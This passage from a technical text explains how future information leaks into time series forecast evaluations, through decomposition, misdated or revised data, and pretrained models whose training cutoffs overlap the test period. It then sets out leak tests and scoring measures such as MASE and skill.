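In *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting*, Safari, Price and Chung (2020) measured how decomposing a series before splitting it affects one-hour-ahead forecasts. They used about a year of electricity demand in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan and a year of output from a 20-megawatt wind farm, and kept the last 20% of each for testing. They ran an extreme learning machine (a simple neural network) and a support vector machine three ways: with the whole series decomposed before the split, with a new decomposition at every test hour using only the data up to then, and with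 no decomposition. MAPE is the average absolute error as a percentage of the actual value.

| Series and measure | Model | Whole series first | Step by step | No decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, MAPE | Extreme learning machine | 0.58% | 3.21% | 1.18% |
| Demand, MAPE | Support vector machine | 0.68% | 2.77% | 1.12% |
| Wind, RMSE | Extreme learning machine | 0.88 | 3.18 | 2.25 |
| Wind, RMSE | Support vector machine | 0.93 | 3.24 | 2.18 |

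Decomposing the whole series first makes decomposition look like the best method, with about half the error of a plain model on demand data. Under live conditions, decomposition is the worst method, with more than twice the plain model's error on demand data and over 40% more error than the plain model on wind data.

Leakage explains only part of the gap between the first two result columns. In the step-by-step run, the training components come from a single decomposition of the training period, so nearly every training value has known values both before and after it. At a test origin, the algorithm has to estimate the next peak, and the estimate distorts the most recent part of each component, which matters most for a one-step forecast. The model is therefore trained on clean components but tested on distorted ones. Safari and colleagues call this the boundary effect.

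The training data can therefore contain a leak even if the test data do not. *WaVeFuse* (2026), a system for forecasting share indices, removes noise with a wavelet filter that uses all the samples in the training split. Its stated justification is that the test period stays strictly excluded. That protects the test score from this step, but each training input still contains information from later days, possibly including its own target. The filter's thresholds come from the training data and stay fixed for the test data, but if the filter processes the test period in one pass, the smoothed value for each test day still depends on later days.

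Targets can leak as well. When each component has its own model, the training target is that component's next value, which has to come from some decomposition. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique*, forecast daily water levels at three stations in China. The most careful earlier scheme computed every input step by step but still took its targets from a decomposition of the full series. Correcting the targets as well raised the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a score whose maximum is 1, by 6.4%, 28.8% and 7.0% at the three stations with one decomposition method, and by 1.1% to 3.2% with another. Here the leak made the forecasts worse because the models had learned to predict values that could not be computed at the time.

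A leaky design can even forecast worse than one without leakage. *Comparative study of rainfall prediction based on different decomposition methods of VMD* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports that a stepwise method forecast monthly rainfall at four sites with an average RMSE of 9.02, which was 7.42 lower than with decomposition of the full series. But the stepwise method also forecast rainfall directly with a single model instead of adding up forecasts of components, so the comparison mixes two changes. The stepwise method's efficiency score of 0.94 also looks high for rainfall a month ahead, since the paper says that the atmosphere's "memory" typically lasts only a few weeks.

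The usual remedy is to decompose each input window separately. *VMDNet* (2025) does this for electricity demand, so each component depends only on the observations inside the window. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) decomposes a rolling window and keeps only the last few points of each component as inputs. The distortion at the end of the window remains, but it affects training and test samples alike, and the model can learn to allow for it.

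EMD can also produce more components as a series grows. The maximum number is the base-2 logarithm of the series length, so it rises from 9 to 10 at 1,024 values. A forecaster with one model for each of nine components then has no model for a tenth. Fixed-length windows keep the maximum constant, although the actual number can still vary. Given the results on demand and wind, a decomposition model also needs to beat the same model without decomposition.

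### Matching each value to the moment it became available

The simplest timing error is a shift in the wrong direction, which puts tomorrow's value in today's row. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a less visible version in formulas that predict share returns. In NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, a negative position counts backwards from the end of the array. For the first 200 days, a formula that reads the price 200 days earlier therefore returns prices from the end of the sample, without raising an error. In the bakery series, looking up the sales three days before day 2 would return 29, the figure for day 9.

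Same-day features are another common source of leakage. A share's high and low for a given day are in the same row as its closing price, but they aren't known until the market closes. If the price follows a random walk during the day, the midpoint between the high and the low predicts the close with 45% lower RMSE than the opening price does. The high and low are legitimate inputs for forecasting the next day's close.

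Time zones cause a related error. The New York market closes several hours after Tokyo's on the same calendar date, so using New York's close to forecast Tokyo's close that day is a leak, although Tokyo's close is a fair input for forecasting New York's.

A forecast can also be too late to use. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model whose inputs summarise the whole current day. It can't run before midnight, so people who work from 9 to 5 effectively get a same-day model. Ending the "day" at 5 pm would solve this, though it may cause other problems.

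Many values are published after the period they describe. The US unemployment rate for June comes out in early July, but databases usually list it under 1 June. Sitaula and Opitz use monthly unemployment and consumer sentiment as inputs for daily forecasts and fill each value forward within its reporting period. If this means that every day in June receives the June figure, the model has it up to five weeks early. To prevent this, a dataset should record both the period each value describes and its release date, and the feature code should select values only by release date.

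Text is difficult to date because news and posts about one event can appear over several days. Some of them state the price move that the model is supposed to predict. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) recommends keeping all posts about the same event in one fold and applying strict cut-off times, but describes this preparation as extremely complicated.

Two studies tested language models that forecast past events using a web search limited to earlier dates. Both use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

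In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model scored 0.24 (lower is better) with documents free of later information, the same as with no documents, and 0.108 with documents that strongly revealed the outcome. *ForecastGym* (2026) found leaks in every search service it tested. One service removed every result it dated after the cut-off but let through the 61% of results it left undated. Forecasts from that service's results scored 0.080, far better than any model or the prediction market did with evidence collected live.

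Electricity demand depends on temperature. Historical datasets contain the temperature that occurred, but a live forecaster has only a weather forecast. Suppose a model's error is 2% when it has the true temperature, each degree changes demand by 1.5%, and the temperature forecast is typically off by 2 degrees. If the two errors are independent, the live error is $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} = 3.6$%, almost double the test result. Testing with archived weather forecasts fixes this problem.

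Reanalysis data can leak future information in a less obvious way. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining a modern weather model with archived observations. ERA5, a widely used European reanalysis, processes observations in 12-hour blocks, so its estimate for 10:00 can reflect measurements taken that evening. ERA5 data are also published days later. They can be used for training, but a one-hour-ahead test needs the measurements and forecasts that were available at each forecast origin.

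### Data that change after publication

Some values are available at the origin but are revised later. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) from incomplete surveys and revise it as tax records and fuller surveys arrive. In January 2009, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that GDP had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, but by July 2011 it had revised that figure to 8.9%. A test that feeds the later figure to a forecast for early 2009 uses information that forecasters did not have.

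As-of data, also called vintage data, record the figures as they stood on each past date. The economists Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the best-known US collection at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. For each quarter since late 1965, it holds the macroeconomic series as a forecaster would have found them in the middle of that quarter. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, call such data a "triangular array" because each new vintage adds a quarter and may revise the figures for earlier quarters. This invented example gives quarterly growth in percent.

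| Quarter | As of May | As of August | As of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Q2 | | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Q3 | | | 2.0 |

A forecast made in August should use the values in the August column, 1.4 and 0.5, but a dataset downloaded in November contains 1.6 and 0.9. With the earlier inflation model's slope of 0.72, the 0.4-point difference in the latest value would move the forecast by 0.29 points.

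Vintages also affect the weights and the score. In the August column, the Q1 figure has already been revised, but the Q2 figure has not. In a longer series, most of the training data are old, heavily revised values, while the latest input is always a first estimate. A model that learned from accurate inputs then relies too much on a noisy one. One remedy is to build each training example from the vintage that existed at its origin. For scoring, the tester has to choose before the test which release counts as the actual value, and use it for every model. Q2 growth was 0.5 in the first release and 0.9 in the November release, and either can be a reasonable choice.

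Seasonally adjusted series have the same problem for a different reason. The standard adjustment methods use centred averages wherever later months exist, so the adjusted figure for March changes as April, May and later months arrive. Testing on today's adjusted series therefore has the same leak as using a centred average, even if nobody revises the raw data.

Adjusted share prices can also leak future information. Data providers divide old prices by the ratios of later stock splits to remove artificial jumps, so a share shown at 50 cents in 2005 may have traded at 50 dollars. Companies usually split their shares after a long rise, so a very low adjusted price is a sign of later gains. Daily percentage changes avoid this problem because the adjustment factor cancels.

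### Tests for leaks

Three tests cover most preprocessing errors, but none of them covers everything. The table shows what each is likely to catch.

| Leak | Scrambling the future | Step-by-step features | Implausible win over the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-series scaling | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Centred averages or full decomposition as inputs | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Training targets from a full decomposition | Only if the test retrains the model | No | Rarely |
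| Smoothed test targets | No | No | Usually |
| Wrong shift or same-day features | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Realised weather | Yes, if weather is scrambled too | Yes | Sometimes |
| Late publication, revisions, reanalysis | No | No | Rarely |

Scrambling extends the check described earlier for the evaluation loop to the whole pipeline.

1. Choose an origin $T$ in the test period, run everything from the raw data, and save all forecasts up to the one for $T+1$.
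2. Change every raw value after $T$, in all the input series as well as the target.
3. Run everything again, including the scaling and the feature code.
4. Compare the saved forecasts with the new ones, which should be identical.
5. Repeat with the later rows deleted, and at several other origins.

The changes should be large and irregular. Doubling every later value leaves the ratio of two later prices unchanged, so a formula that uses this ratio would pass. For this kind of check, *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* multiplies and shifts each stock's later prices by different amounts. Deleting the later rows catches features that depend on the length of the series, such as "fraction of the sample elapsed", which changing the values would miss. Any random numbers in the pipeline need a fixed seed, or the forecasts will differ even without leakage.

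Scrambling the data after the forecast origin can't detect a value with the wrong date. If June's unemployment rate is in the row for 1 June, the test leaves it unchanged at a mid-June origin, even though the rate hasn't been published yet. Revised data pass the test for the same reason.

In the step-by-step comparison, the tester computes the features in one batch, as usual, and then again at perhaps 50 origins, each time using only the data up to that origin. Unlike the scrambling test, this identifies the faulty feature, because its values differ by more than rounding error. Small differences near the start of a series can be harmless, because recursive features such as exponential averages depend on where they start. The comparison doesn't detect faults in the targets.

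A stronger version compares batch features with those a live system saved as it ran. This is the only test in the group that also catches late publication and revisions, because the saved values are the ones the system had at the time. It covers only the period since saving began.

The third test compares the model with the naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that series such as share prices and wind speed are close to random walks, where improvements over the naive forecast are often only a few percent. If a model halves the naive error on a share index, future data has probably leaked into it. Halving the naive error may be ordinary for hourly electricity demand, which has strong daily cycles, so last year's value or a simple seasonal model is a more informative benchmark there. The test misses small leaks, and it misses large ones in a model that would otherwise be poor.

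The tester can settle what counts as an implausible result by running the pipeline on simulated random walks. No model can beat the naive forecast on these except by luck, so if the model clearly beats it on average over 20 or more series, the pipeline has a leak. This test would expose a smoothed target, which the first two tests miss, but not late or revised data, because simulated series have no publication dates. For those, someone has to check when each value of each input first appeared.

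## Leakage through weights that have already seen the test period

Parametric leakage, which Xu and colleagues locate in a model's weights, is easy to avoid when the tester trains the model. But a pretrained forecasting model has often learned its weights from data that run past the tester's first forecast origin.

### Weights with their own cutoff date

A pretrained forecasting model learns one set of weights from a large collection of series, and users apply it to new series without further training. Well-known examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai, whose successors include Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2.0. These models are a clear case of fixed weights with rolling inputs, because the tester fits nothing and each new observation only extends the model's context.

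Every forecast from a pretrained model has two cutoff dates, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, explain. For one step ahead,

$$\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = f(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta_\tau)$$

where $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the history up to the origin $t$, and $\theta_\tau$ stands for weights learned from data up to $\tau$, the training cutoff. The evaluation loop keeps later values out of $\mathcal{X}_t$ but has no control over $\tau$. A forecast for January 2010 may use only returns up to December 2009 and still come from weights trained on data through 2015.

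The leak tests for preprocessing can't detect this leakage. Scrambling every value after the origin leaves the forecast unchanged, because the weights were final before the test began. The model also shows no false skill on simulated random walks, because they weren't in its training data. The tester therefore has to find out the training cutoff. If the developers don't publish it, the model's release date is a safe substitute, because training data can't be newer than the model.

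### Direct and indirect leakage

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct from indirect leakage. Leakage is direct when the training data included the test series itself, and indirect when it included a different but correlated series from the same dates. For example, a model trained on the German DAX index through early 2020 has information about the pandemic crash, which also hit the American S&P 500.

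In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of direct leakage. The milder form is training on the early part of a test series, and the more serious form is training on the test dates. The early part contains no future information, and a bakery that fits its own model uses the same kind of data. But training on it undermines any claim that the model can forecast a series it was not trained on, which is what these benchmarks are meant to measure.

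Overlap between training and test data is common because developers and testers use the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6% of them, about 24, had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. One dataset of Australian electricity demand was used to train Lag-Llama and to test Chronos and TimesFM on supposedly unseen data.

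Searching for a dataset by name can miss copies of it. The same electricity consumption data appear as "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third, and another dataset is a copy of the Australian demand series divided by 1,000.

### What overlapping series are worth

Meyer and colleagues tested indirect leakage on the S&P 500's 2020 values. They trained a small transformer on each of two nearly identical collections of 484 series. Both collections included seven other stock indices but not the S&P 500. The index data stopped in December 2019 in one collection and ran through December 2020 in the other.

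Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was 190 index points with the overlapping data and 217 without, a reduction of about 12%. The overlap lowered the error in eight of ten runs with different random starts. For the rest of the year, both average errors were about 108 points. The ten runs all cover the same crash, so they are weak evidence about other events.

The effect can be larger when nearly all the training series are related to the target. In an experiment on passenger numbers in Madrid that Meyer and colleagues describe, Rodrigo and Ortiz withheld the metro series and trained on bus, road and train data. Extending those series through the test period cut the error on the metro series by 43%.

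### Moirai with and without the benchmark's data

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on direct leakage. It is a widely used benchmark, and *Moirai 2.0* (2025), for instance, reports results for 30 pretrained models on it. Aksu and colleagues found that the original Moirai's training data overlapped with the benchmark, so they trained new versions on a collection without the overlap. The table gives the percentage error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, and lower is better. For the five-minute and hourly data, the short, medium and long horizons are 48, 480 and 720 steps.

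| Data | Horizon | Small, original | Small, retrained | Large, original | Large, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, 5-minute | Short | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Seattle traffic, 5-minute | Medium | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Seattle traffic, 5-minute | Long | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Seattle traffic, daily | Short | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| M_DENSE traffic, hourly | Short | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
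| M_DENSE traffic, hourly | Long | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.69 |
| M_DENSE traffic, daily | Short | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The large original model did far better on the high-frequency data, while the small one gained little. There was no advantage on daily data. Meyer and colleagues report average gaps across four of the traffic and taxi datasets of 0.08 at short horizons, 0.15 at medium and 0.29 at long ones. Some of the hourly Seattle figures in the source are copies of the M_DENSE results, but excluding them only changes the medium and long averages to 0.17 and 0.30. If the pattern continues below 48 steps, the advantage in a one-step test would be smaller still, because the latest observation already contains most of the information the model needs.

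The comparison doesn't isolate leakage, because the two versions were trained on different collections and so differ in much more than the overlapping data. It is also unclear whether the overlap was test data, as Meyer and colleagues describe it, or the benchmark's training portion, as the rain-gauge study below describes it. If it was the training portion, the table mostly shows the benefit of training on the same sensors' earlier history.

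### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) avoided retraining by finding a natural comparison group for the released Chronos models. Chronos's training data include daily rainfall from one group of US gauges but not from other gauges in the same national network. They took 299 stretches of record from the first group and 300 from the second, all from 2010 to 2014, each with 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast. They confirmed that the first group was in the training data by matching it value by value against the published training files, and relied on the list of training datasets to establish that the second group was absent.

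The measure was the model's training loss, token cross-entropy. Chronos converts each value into one of a fixed set of categories and assigns a probability to each one. The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the category that occurred. Two better-known error measures barely differed between models, because about 73% of the days were dry.

In all four sizes of Chronos, the loss was 3% to 4% higher for the gauges in the training data, though it should be lower if training on a gauge's record helped. This is partly because these gauges are harder to forecast, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for a measure of difficulty that uses only the rainfall data. The loss was still about 2% higher after the adjustment, which is evidence against leakage.

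They then calculated how large a hidden advantage could be, given the uncertainty. For the model with 46 million parameters, the 95% interval for the adjusted gap runs from −6.46 to 12.89, in units of the loss. Dividing the size of the lower end by 134.65, the average loss for the gauges outside the training data, gives an upper limit of 4.8% on the advantage. Across the four models the limit is 4.8% to 5.2%, or 5.2% to 5.7% if the calculation allows for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms. With an advantage of 4.8%, a model would assign about 10% more probability to the values that occurred.

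As a check, Yang and colleagues ran five models from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families, whose listed training data do not include the gauges. These models also did worse on the first group, so the difference probably comes from the gauges themselves. Comparing Chronos with these models gives a limit of 5.8% without any adjustment for difficulty.

These limits do not show that the effect is zero. The study could have reliably detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more. The limits are tighter than that because the measured gap happened to be in the opposite direction. They are also valid only if the adjustment captures every relevant difference between the two groups of gauges.

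### Why newer data were not a fair comparison

The obvious way to measure leakage is to compare a model's errors on its training data with its errors on data recorded after its release. Yang and colleagues also collected 1,055 stretches of data from June 2024 onwards, which no version of the tested models could have learned from. The 46-million-parameter model's average loss was 124.4 on these, against 139.7 on the gauges in its training data. Taken at face value, this would mean that training on a gauge raised the loss by 12%.

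The newer rainfall was easier to forecast. Even among gauges that were never in the training data, the loss was 10.2 lower after June 2024 than in 2010 to 2014, which is about twice the gap between gauges in the training data and gauges outside it. A simple statistic of the raw rainfall, computed without a forecasting model, also distinguished the two periods. Yang and colleagues had set a limit for such differences before running any model, and the difference between the periods exceeded it.

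### What the rain-gauge limit leaves out

The limit covers only the benefit of having a gauge's own record in the training data, beyond what the model learned from other records of the same weather. The comparison gauges were also exposed to indirect leakage, because their median distance from a gauge in the training data was 39 kilometres and the training data included the ERA5 reanalysis of the same days. If learning about the same storms from other instruments improved both groups' forecasts by 12%, the gap between the groups would still be zero.

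General familiarity with American weather also cancels out in the comparison. Yang and colleagues argue that such familiarity may not count as leakage, since learning a subject is the purpose of pretraining. The result also covers only one family of models and one variable, daily rainfall, which is unusually irregular. A series with a strong repeating pattern may be much easier to memorise.

### How many copies it takes

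To see when a model would memorise a series, Yang and colleagues planted rainfall windows in a small collection and continued training six models on it. The planted windows were exact copies, near-duplicates (correlation 0.99 with the original) and blends of the original with another window. A window counted as memorised if its forecasts improved clearly more than those for windows that were never planted. Planted windows appeared up to 320 times during training.

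| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Chronos, 709 million | 8 | Not detected | Not detected |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Not detected | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

Each entry is the lowest number of exposures at which either of two statistical tests found an effect. Repeating the Moirai run with a higher learning rate, and scoring it with a different loss, also gave no sign of memorisation.

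Ordinary pretraining gives far less exposure. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in about 1.2 of Chronos's training samples, not counting blends, and that any particular 576-day window had about a 1 in 551 chance of appearing whole. The planted copies also made up 19% of the small collection and were the last thing the models learned, so memorising them was probably easier than in pretraining. TimesFM is the most concerning model because its published training schedule implies several passes over the data and it also memorised near-duplicates.

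### When later training data make forecasts worse

Chen and colleagues used versions of Chronos and TimesFM that Rahimikia and colleagues had trained from scratch on financial data. There was a separate version for each year-end, so they could give several versions the same history and change only the training cutoff. They forecast the US stock market's monthly return above the risk-free rate, at horizons of one to twelve months. The fair version for a forecast in a given year is the one trained on data through the end of the previous year.

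Versions whose training data ran one to three years later were less accurate in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. Chen and colleagues also compared two one-year updates. Moving the training cutoff forward to the end of the year before the forecast cut the squared error by 0.7% of the error of a simple historical average. Moving it another year, into the period being forecast, raised the error by 5.7%.

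A short calculation shows how more information can hurt. Let $e$ be the fair version's error and $D$ the change in the forecast when a later version replaces it. The squared error falls by

$$2eD - D^2$$

which is positive only if the forecast moves towards the outcome and by less than twice the error. If the fair forecast is 0.5% and the market returns 1%, any new forecast between 0.5% and 1.5% is an improvement. The later versions changed the forecasts a great deal. With the largest TimesFM version, moving the cutoff into the forecast year reversed the sign of the one-month forecast in 28% of months. But the changes were only weakly related to the errors.

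Chen and colleagues suggest that relationships learned from later markets may fit earlier markets less well. That doesn't explain why accuracy drops as soon as training reaches the forecast year itself. The result also depends on the training data, since later versions were more accurate in 12 of the 20 combinations when trained on firms from around the world instead of only US firms. A later cutoff therefore makes a test invalid, but the score may be too high or too low.

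### Language models and their knowledge cutoffs

Language models can also forecast numbers, and their training text may describe the events that drove a series. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for this leakage in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, using their TimesX benchmark on 120 weekly series of Google search interest. They split the test period at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The errors below are scaled by those of a naive forecast.

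| Model | Type | Error before June 2024 | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained forecasting model | 0.563 | 0.573 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained forecasting model | 0.691 | 0.696 |

The language models' errors rose by roughly 15% and 12%, and Gemini lost its lead over TimesFM-2.5. The forecasting models' errors rose by less than 2%. According to their published data descriptions, neither forecasting model had trained on these series in either period, so the small rise suggests that the later dates were not much harder. A before-and-after comparison of the language models alone would lack this control, which assumes that a harder period would affect both types of model alike.

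*DatedGPT* (2026), a study of language models with dated training cutoffs, found a similar advantage in finance. Trading signals from one model earned 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when its training data ran past the test dates and 28.3 when it did not. One of the three model families showed no such gain.

### Do the findings conflict?

These results mostly measure different things. The rain-gauge limit of about 5% applies to a gauge's own record, while the 12% on the S&P 500 comes from related series, whose effect the rain-gauge comparison cancels out. The TimesX result concerns outcomes described in text. A major event may appear in thousands of documents, and that exposure is probably closer to the planted doses than to Chronos's single pass over each day of rain.

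Differences in model size and data may explain why the retraining comparison found large gains for Moirai while the planting experiment found no memorisation. The planting experiment tested only the small Moirai, because the large one could not be trained stably, and the small model also gained little in the retraining comparison. One experiment used repetitive traffic data and the other used irregular rainfall data.

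The stock market results point in opposite directions. In one study, which covers a single crash, the overlap helped during the crash and made no difference on average afterward. The other study averages over about two decades of monthly forecasts. Knowledge of a crash could improve forecasts in crash months and distort them in ordinary ones, but neither study tests this.

### Remedies and what they cost

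| Remedy | Direct leakage | Indirect leakage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported overlap | Reduced, if reports are accurate | Not addressed | Depends on trust |
| Withheld test data | Removed | Remains if the dates precede the cutoff | Little feedback on errors |
| Test dates after every training cutoff | Removed | Removed | Short tests that soon go out of date |
| Separate versions for each cutoff | Removed | Removed | Repeated training |

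fev-bench relies on self-reporting. Anyone who submits a pretrained model must state, for each task, whether any part of the dataset was in its training data at the same frequency. The benchmark discards the model's scores on those tasks and substitutes those of Chronos-Bolt, an older model with no reported overlap. Dropping the tasks for one model would score each model on a different set, and dropping them for everyone would shrink the benchmark with every submission.

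The reported overlap is 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2, so more than a quarter of Moirai-2.0's result measures a different model. Shchur and colleagues, several of whom also develop Chronos, found that the ranking of the other models stayed the same when they left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks flagged for any remaining model. Their rule does not treat data as overlapping if the model saw it only at another frequency. Meyer and colleagues argue that such data should count as overlap, because hourly and daily versions of a series follow the same trends.

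Automatic detection of leakage could one day replace trust in what is reported about a model's training data. *TSFMAudit* (2026) checks for overlap by briefly fine-tuning a model on a dataset and observing how it adapts. It beat simpler detectors in tests on 6 models and 187 datasets, but its conclusion calls the task challenging. On the rain gauges, four detectors based on the model's loss did no better than guessing.

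Withholding the test series keeps them out of everyone's training data. However, the organisers have to limit submissions, and researchers can't see which series their model gets wrong, so withheld data suit a final ranking better than model development. Training on related public series from the same dates can still leak information about the test period.

Meyer and colleagues recommend test dates later than the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison. This prevents leakage by both routes, and comparing models on the same dates is fair even if those dates are easy to forecast. Scores from different periods are not comparable, as the rainfall data showed. Adding a model with a later cutoff also moves the starting date forward. Liu and colleagues designed TimesX so that they can refresh it automatically, but they left out monthly and quarterly series because July 2024 to August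 2025 contained only about 13 monthly or 4 quarterly values.

Training a separate version for each cutoff, as in the financial study, allows a long test on past data, but it requires a new training run each year, and the model's design still benefits from later research. For a bakery forecasting daily sales, waiting for new data is cheaper, since one year after the cutoff gives 365 one-step forecasts. A forecaster of quarterly GDP would get only four in the same year, so training separate versions may be the only way to test a pretrained model over more than one business cycle.

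## Scoring the forecasts: baselines, error measures and uncertainty

The frozen inflation model had a one-step RMSE of 3.29 percentage points. To judge whether that is good, a tester has to compare it with the error of a trivial baseline forecast and check whether the difference could be due to chance alone.

### Why the naive forecast is hard to beat one step ahead

No method can beat the naive forecast on a random walk except by luck, and the naive forecast is also strong on series that do have predictable structure. Take an AR(1) series that fluctuates around a mean of zero with slope $\varphi$, and a forecaster who knows $\varphi$ exactly. At horizon $h$, the naive forecast's mean squared error (MSE) exceeds this ideal forecaster's by the factor

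$$\frac{2}{1+\varphi^{h}}$$

With $\varphi = 0.9$, the naive forecast is 78% worse than the optimal forecast at 20 steps but only 5% worse at one step, because the latest value already contains nearly all the useful information about the next one. In practice, a forecaster also has to estimate the weights, and the estimation error from fitting ten weights on 200 observations would cancel the 5% advantage.

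On seasonal data, the seasonal naive forecast is the better baseline. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, compared simple baselines with fitted linear models on eight public datasets, at horizons of 96 and 720 steps. On daily exchange rates, repeating the last value beat every fitted model, with an MSE of 0.081 against 0.084 for the full linear model at 96 days and 0.810 against 0.916 at 720. On hourly road traffic, the full linear model beat the seasonal naive forecast by 68% at 96 hours. The seasonal naive forecast repeated the previous day, so it used Sunday's traffic to forecast Monday's, which probably accounts for some of that margin. Repeating the previous week would have been a harder test. Ait Yahia and colleagues also found that papers using these datasets almost never report a seasonal naive score.

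### A random walk with an R-squared of 0.98

R-squared is a common score for forecasts. It compares the squared errors with the spread of the actual values around their own mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

Suppose a price follows a random walk for 250 days, with steps that have a standard deviation of 1. The naive forecast has an MSE of 1, while the variance of the price around its own mean averages about $250/6 = 41.7$. The naive forecast's R-squared is therefore about $1 - 1/41.7 = 0.98$. Over 1,000 days it would be about 0.994.

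Scoring the same forecasts on daily changes gives an R-squared of about zero, because the naive forecast always predicts no change and the actual changes are pure noise. R-squared on levels is high because its denominator is the error from predicting the test-period mean every day, which is a very poor forecast for a wandering price. R-squared on levels also hardly distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each naive forecast raises the MSE by 25% but lowers the R-squared only from 0.976 to 0.970.

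A chart of these forecasts against the actual prices looks impressive for the same reason. The naive forecast is the price series shifted one day to the right, so the two lines almost touch. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers notice the small horizontal distance, whereas the error is the vertical distance. They suggest a scatter plot of forecasts against actual values, and recommend using plots mostly as a sanity check. For a series close to a random walk, a scatter plot of predicted changes against actual changes is more revealing, since the naive forecasts all fall on a vertical line at zero.

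### Scaled errors and skill

MAE and RMSE are in the units of the series, so a tester can't meaningfully average them across bread sales and electricity demand. Percentage errors have no units, but they can become very large when the actual value is near zero. If the temperature is 0.5 degrees and the forecast is 1.5, the error is 200%.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in 2006. It divides the test MAE by the average error that a one-step naive forecast made on the training data:

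$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+P} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

Here $T$ is the number of training observations, $P$ is the number of test forecasts, and $m$ is the season length, or 1 if there is no season.

In the bakery example, daily sales changed by 1.4 loaves on average over the six training days. The smoothing model's test MAE was 3.72 loaves, so its MASE is 2.66. The naive forecast had a test MAE of 3.25 loaves and a MASE of 2.32. Its MASE is above 1 because sales changed more from day to day during the test than during the training days, which set the scale. Comparing a model's MASE with 1 therefore doesn't show whether the model beat the naive forecast on the test dates.

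Skill makes that comparison directly, using errors from the same dates:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The smoothing model's skill is $1 - 3.72/3.25 = -0.14$, so its MAE was 14% higher than the naive forecast's. Skill can also be calculated with MSE.

Averaging scaled errors over many series can also mislead. In one group of series in *TFB* (2024), a benchmark of forecasting methods, linear regression was the most accurate method on 603 series, more than any other method, yet its average MASE was 7.8 billion. Either a few of its forecasts were extremely far off, or a few series barely changed in training, which made the MASE denominator almost zero. The median over series, or the number of series on which each method is most accurate, is much less sensitive to such cases.

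The choice between MAE and RMSE also matters because the median of the possible outcomes minimises absolute error, while the mean minimises squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise studies that train the new model to minimise absolute error and its competitors to minimise squared error, then score them all by MAE.

### When the score doesn't depend on the model

MASE can fail to distinguish a model from a trivial forecast on daily rainfall. In a study that looked for leakage in the pretrained Chronos models, Yang and colleagues computed a MASE of 0.6398 for the 46-million-parameter version on rain-gauge records. A forecast of zero rain every day gets the same score.

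MASE scores the median of Chronos's forecast distribution, which was zero on most days because most days were dry. The 20-million-parameter model and each larger version had exactly the same MASE on 97% to 99% of the test windows. The weighted quantile loss, another common measure, differed between model sizes only in the third decimal place.

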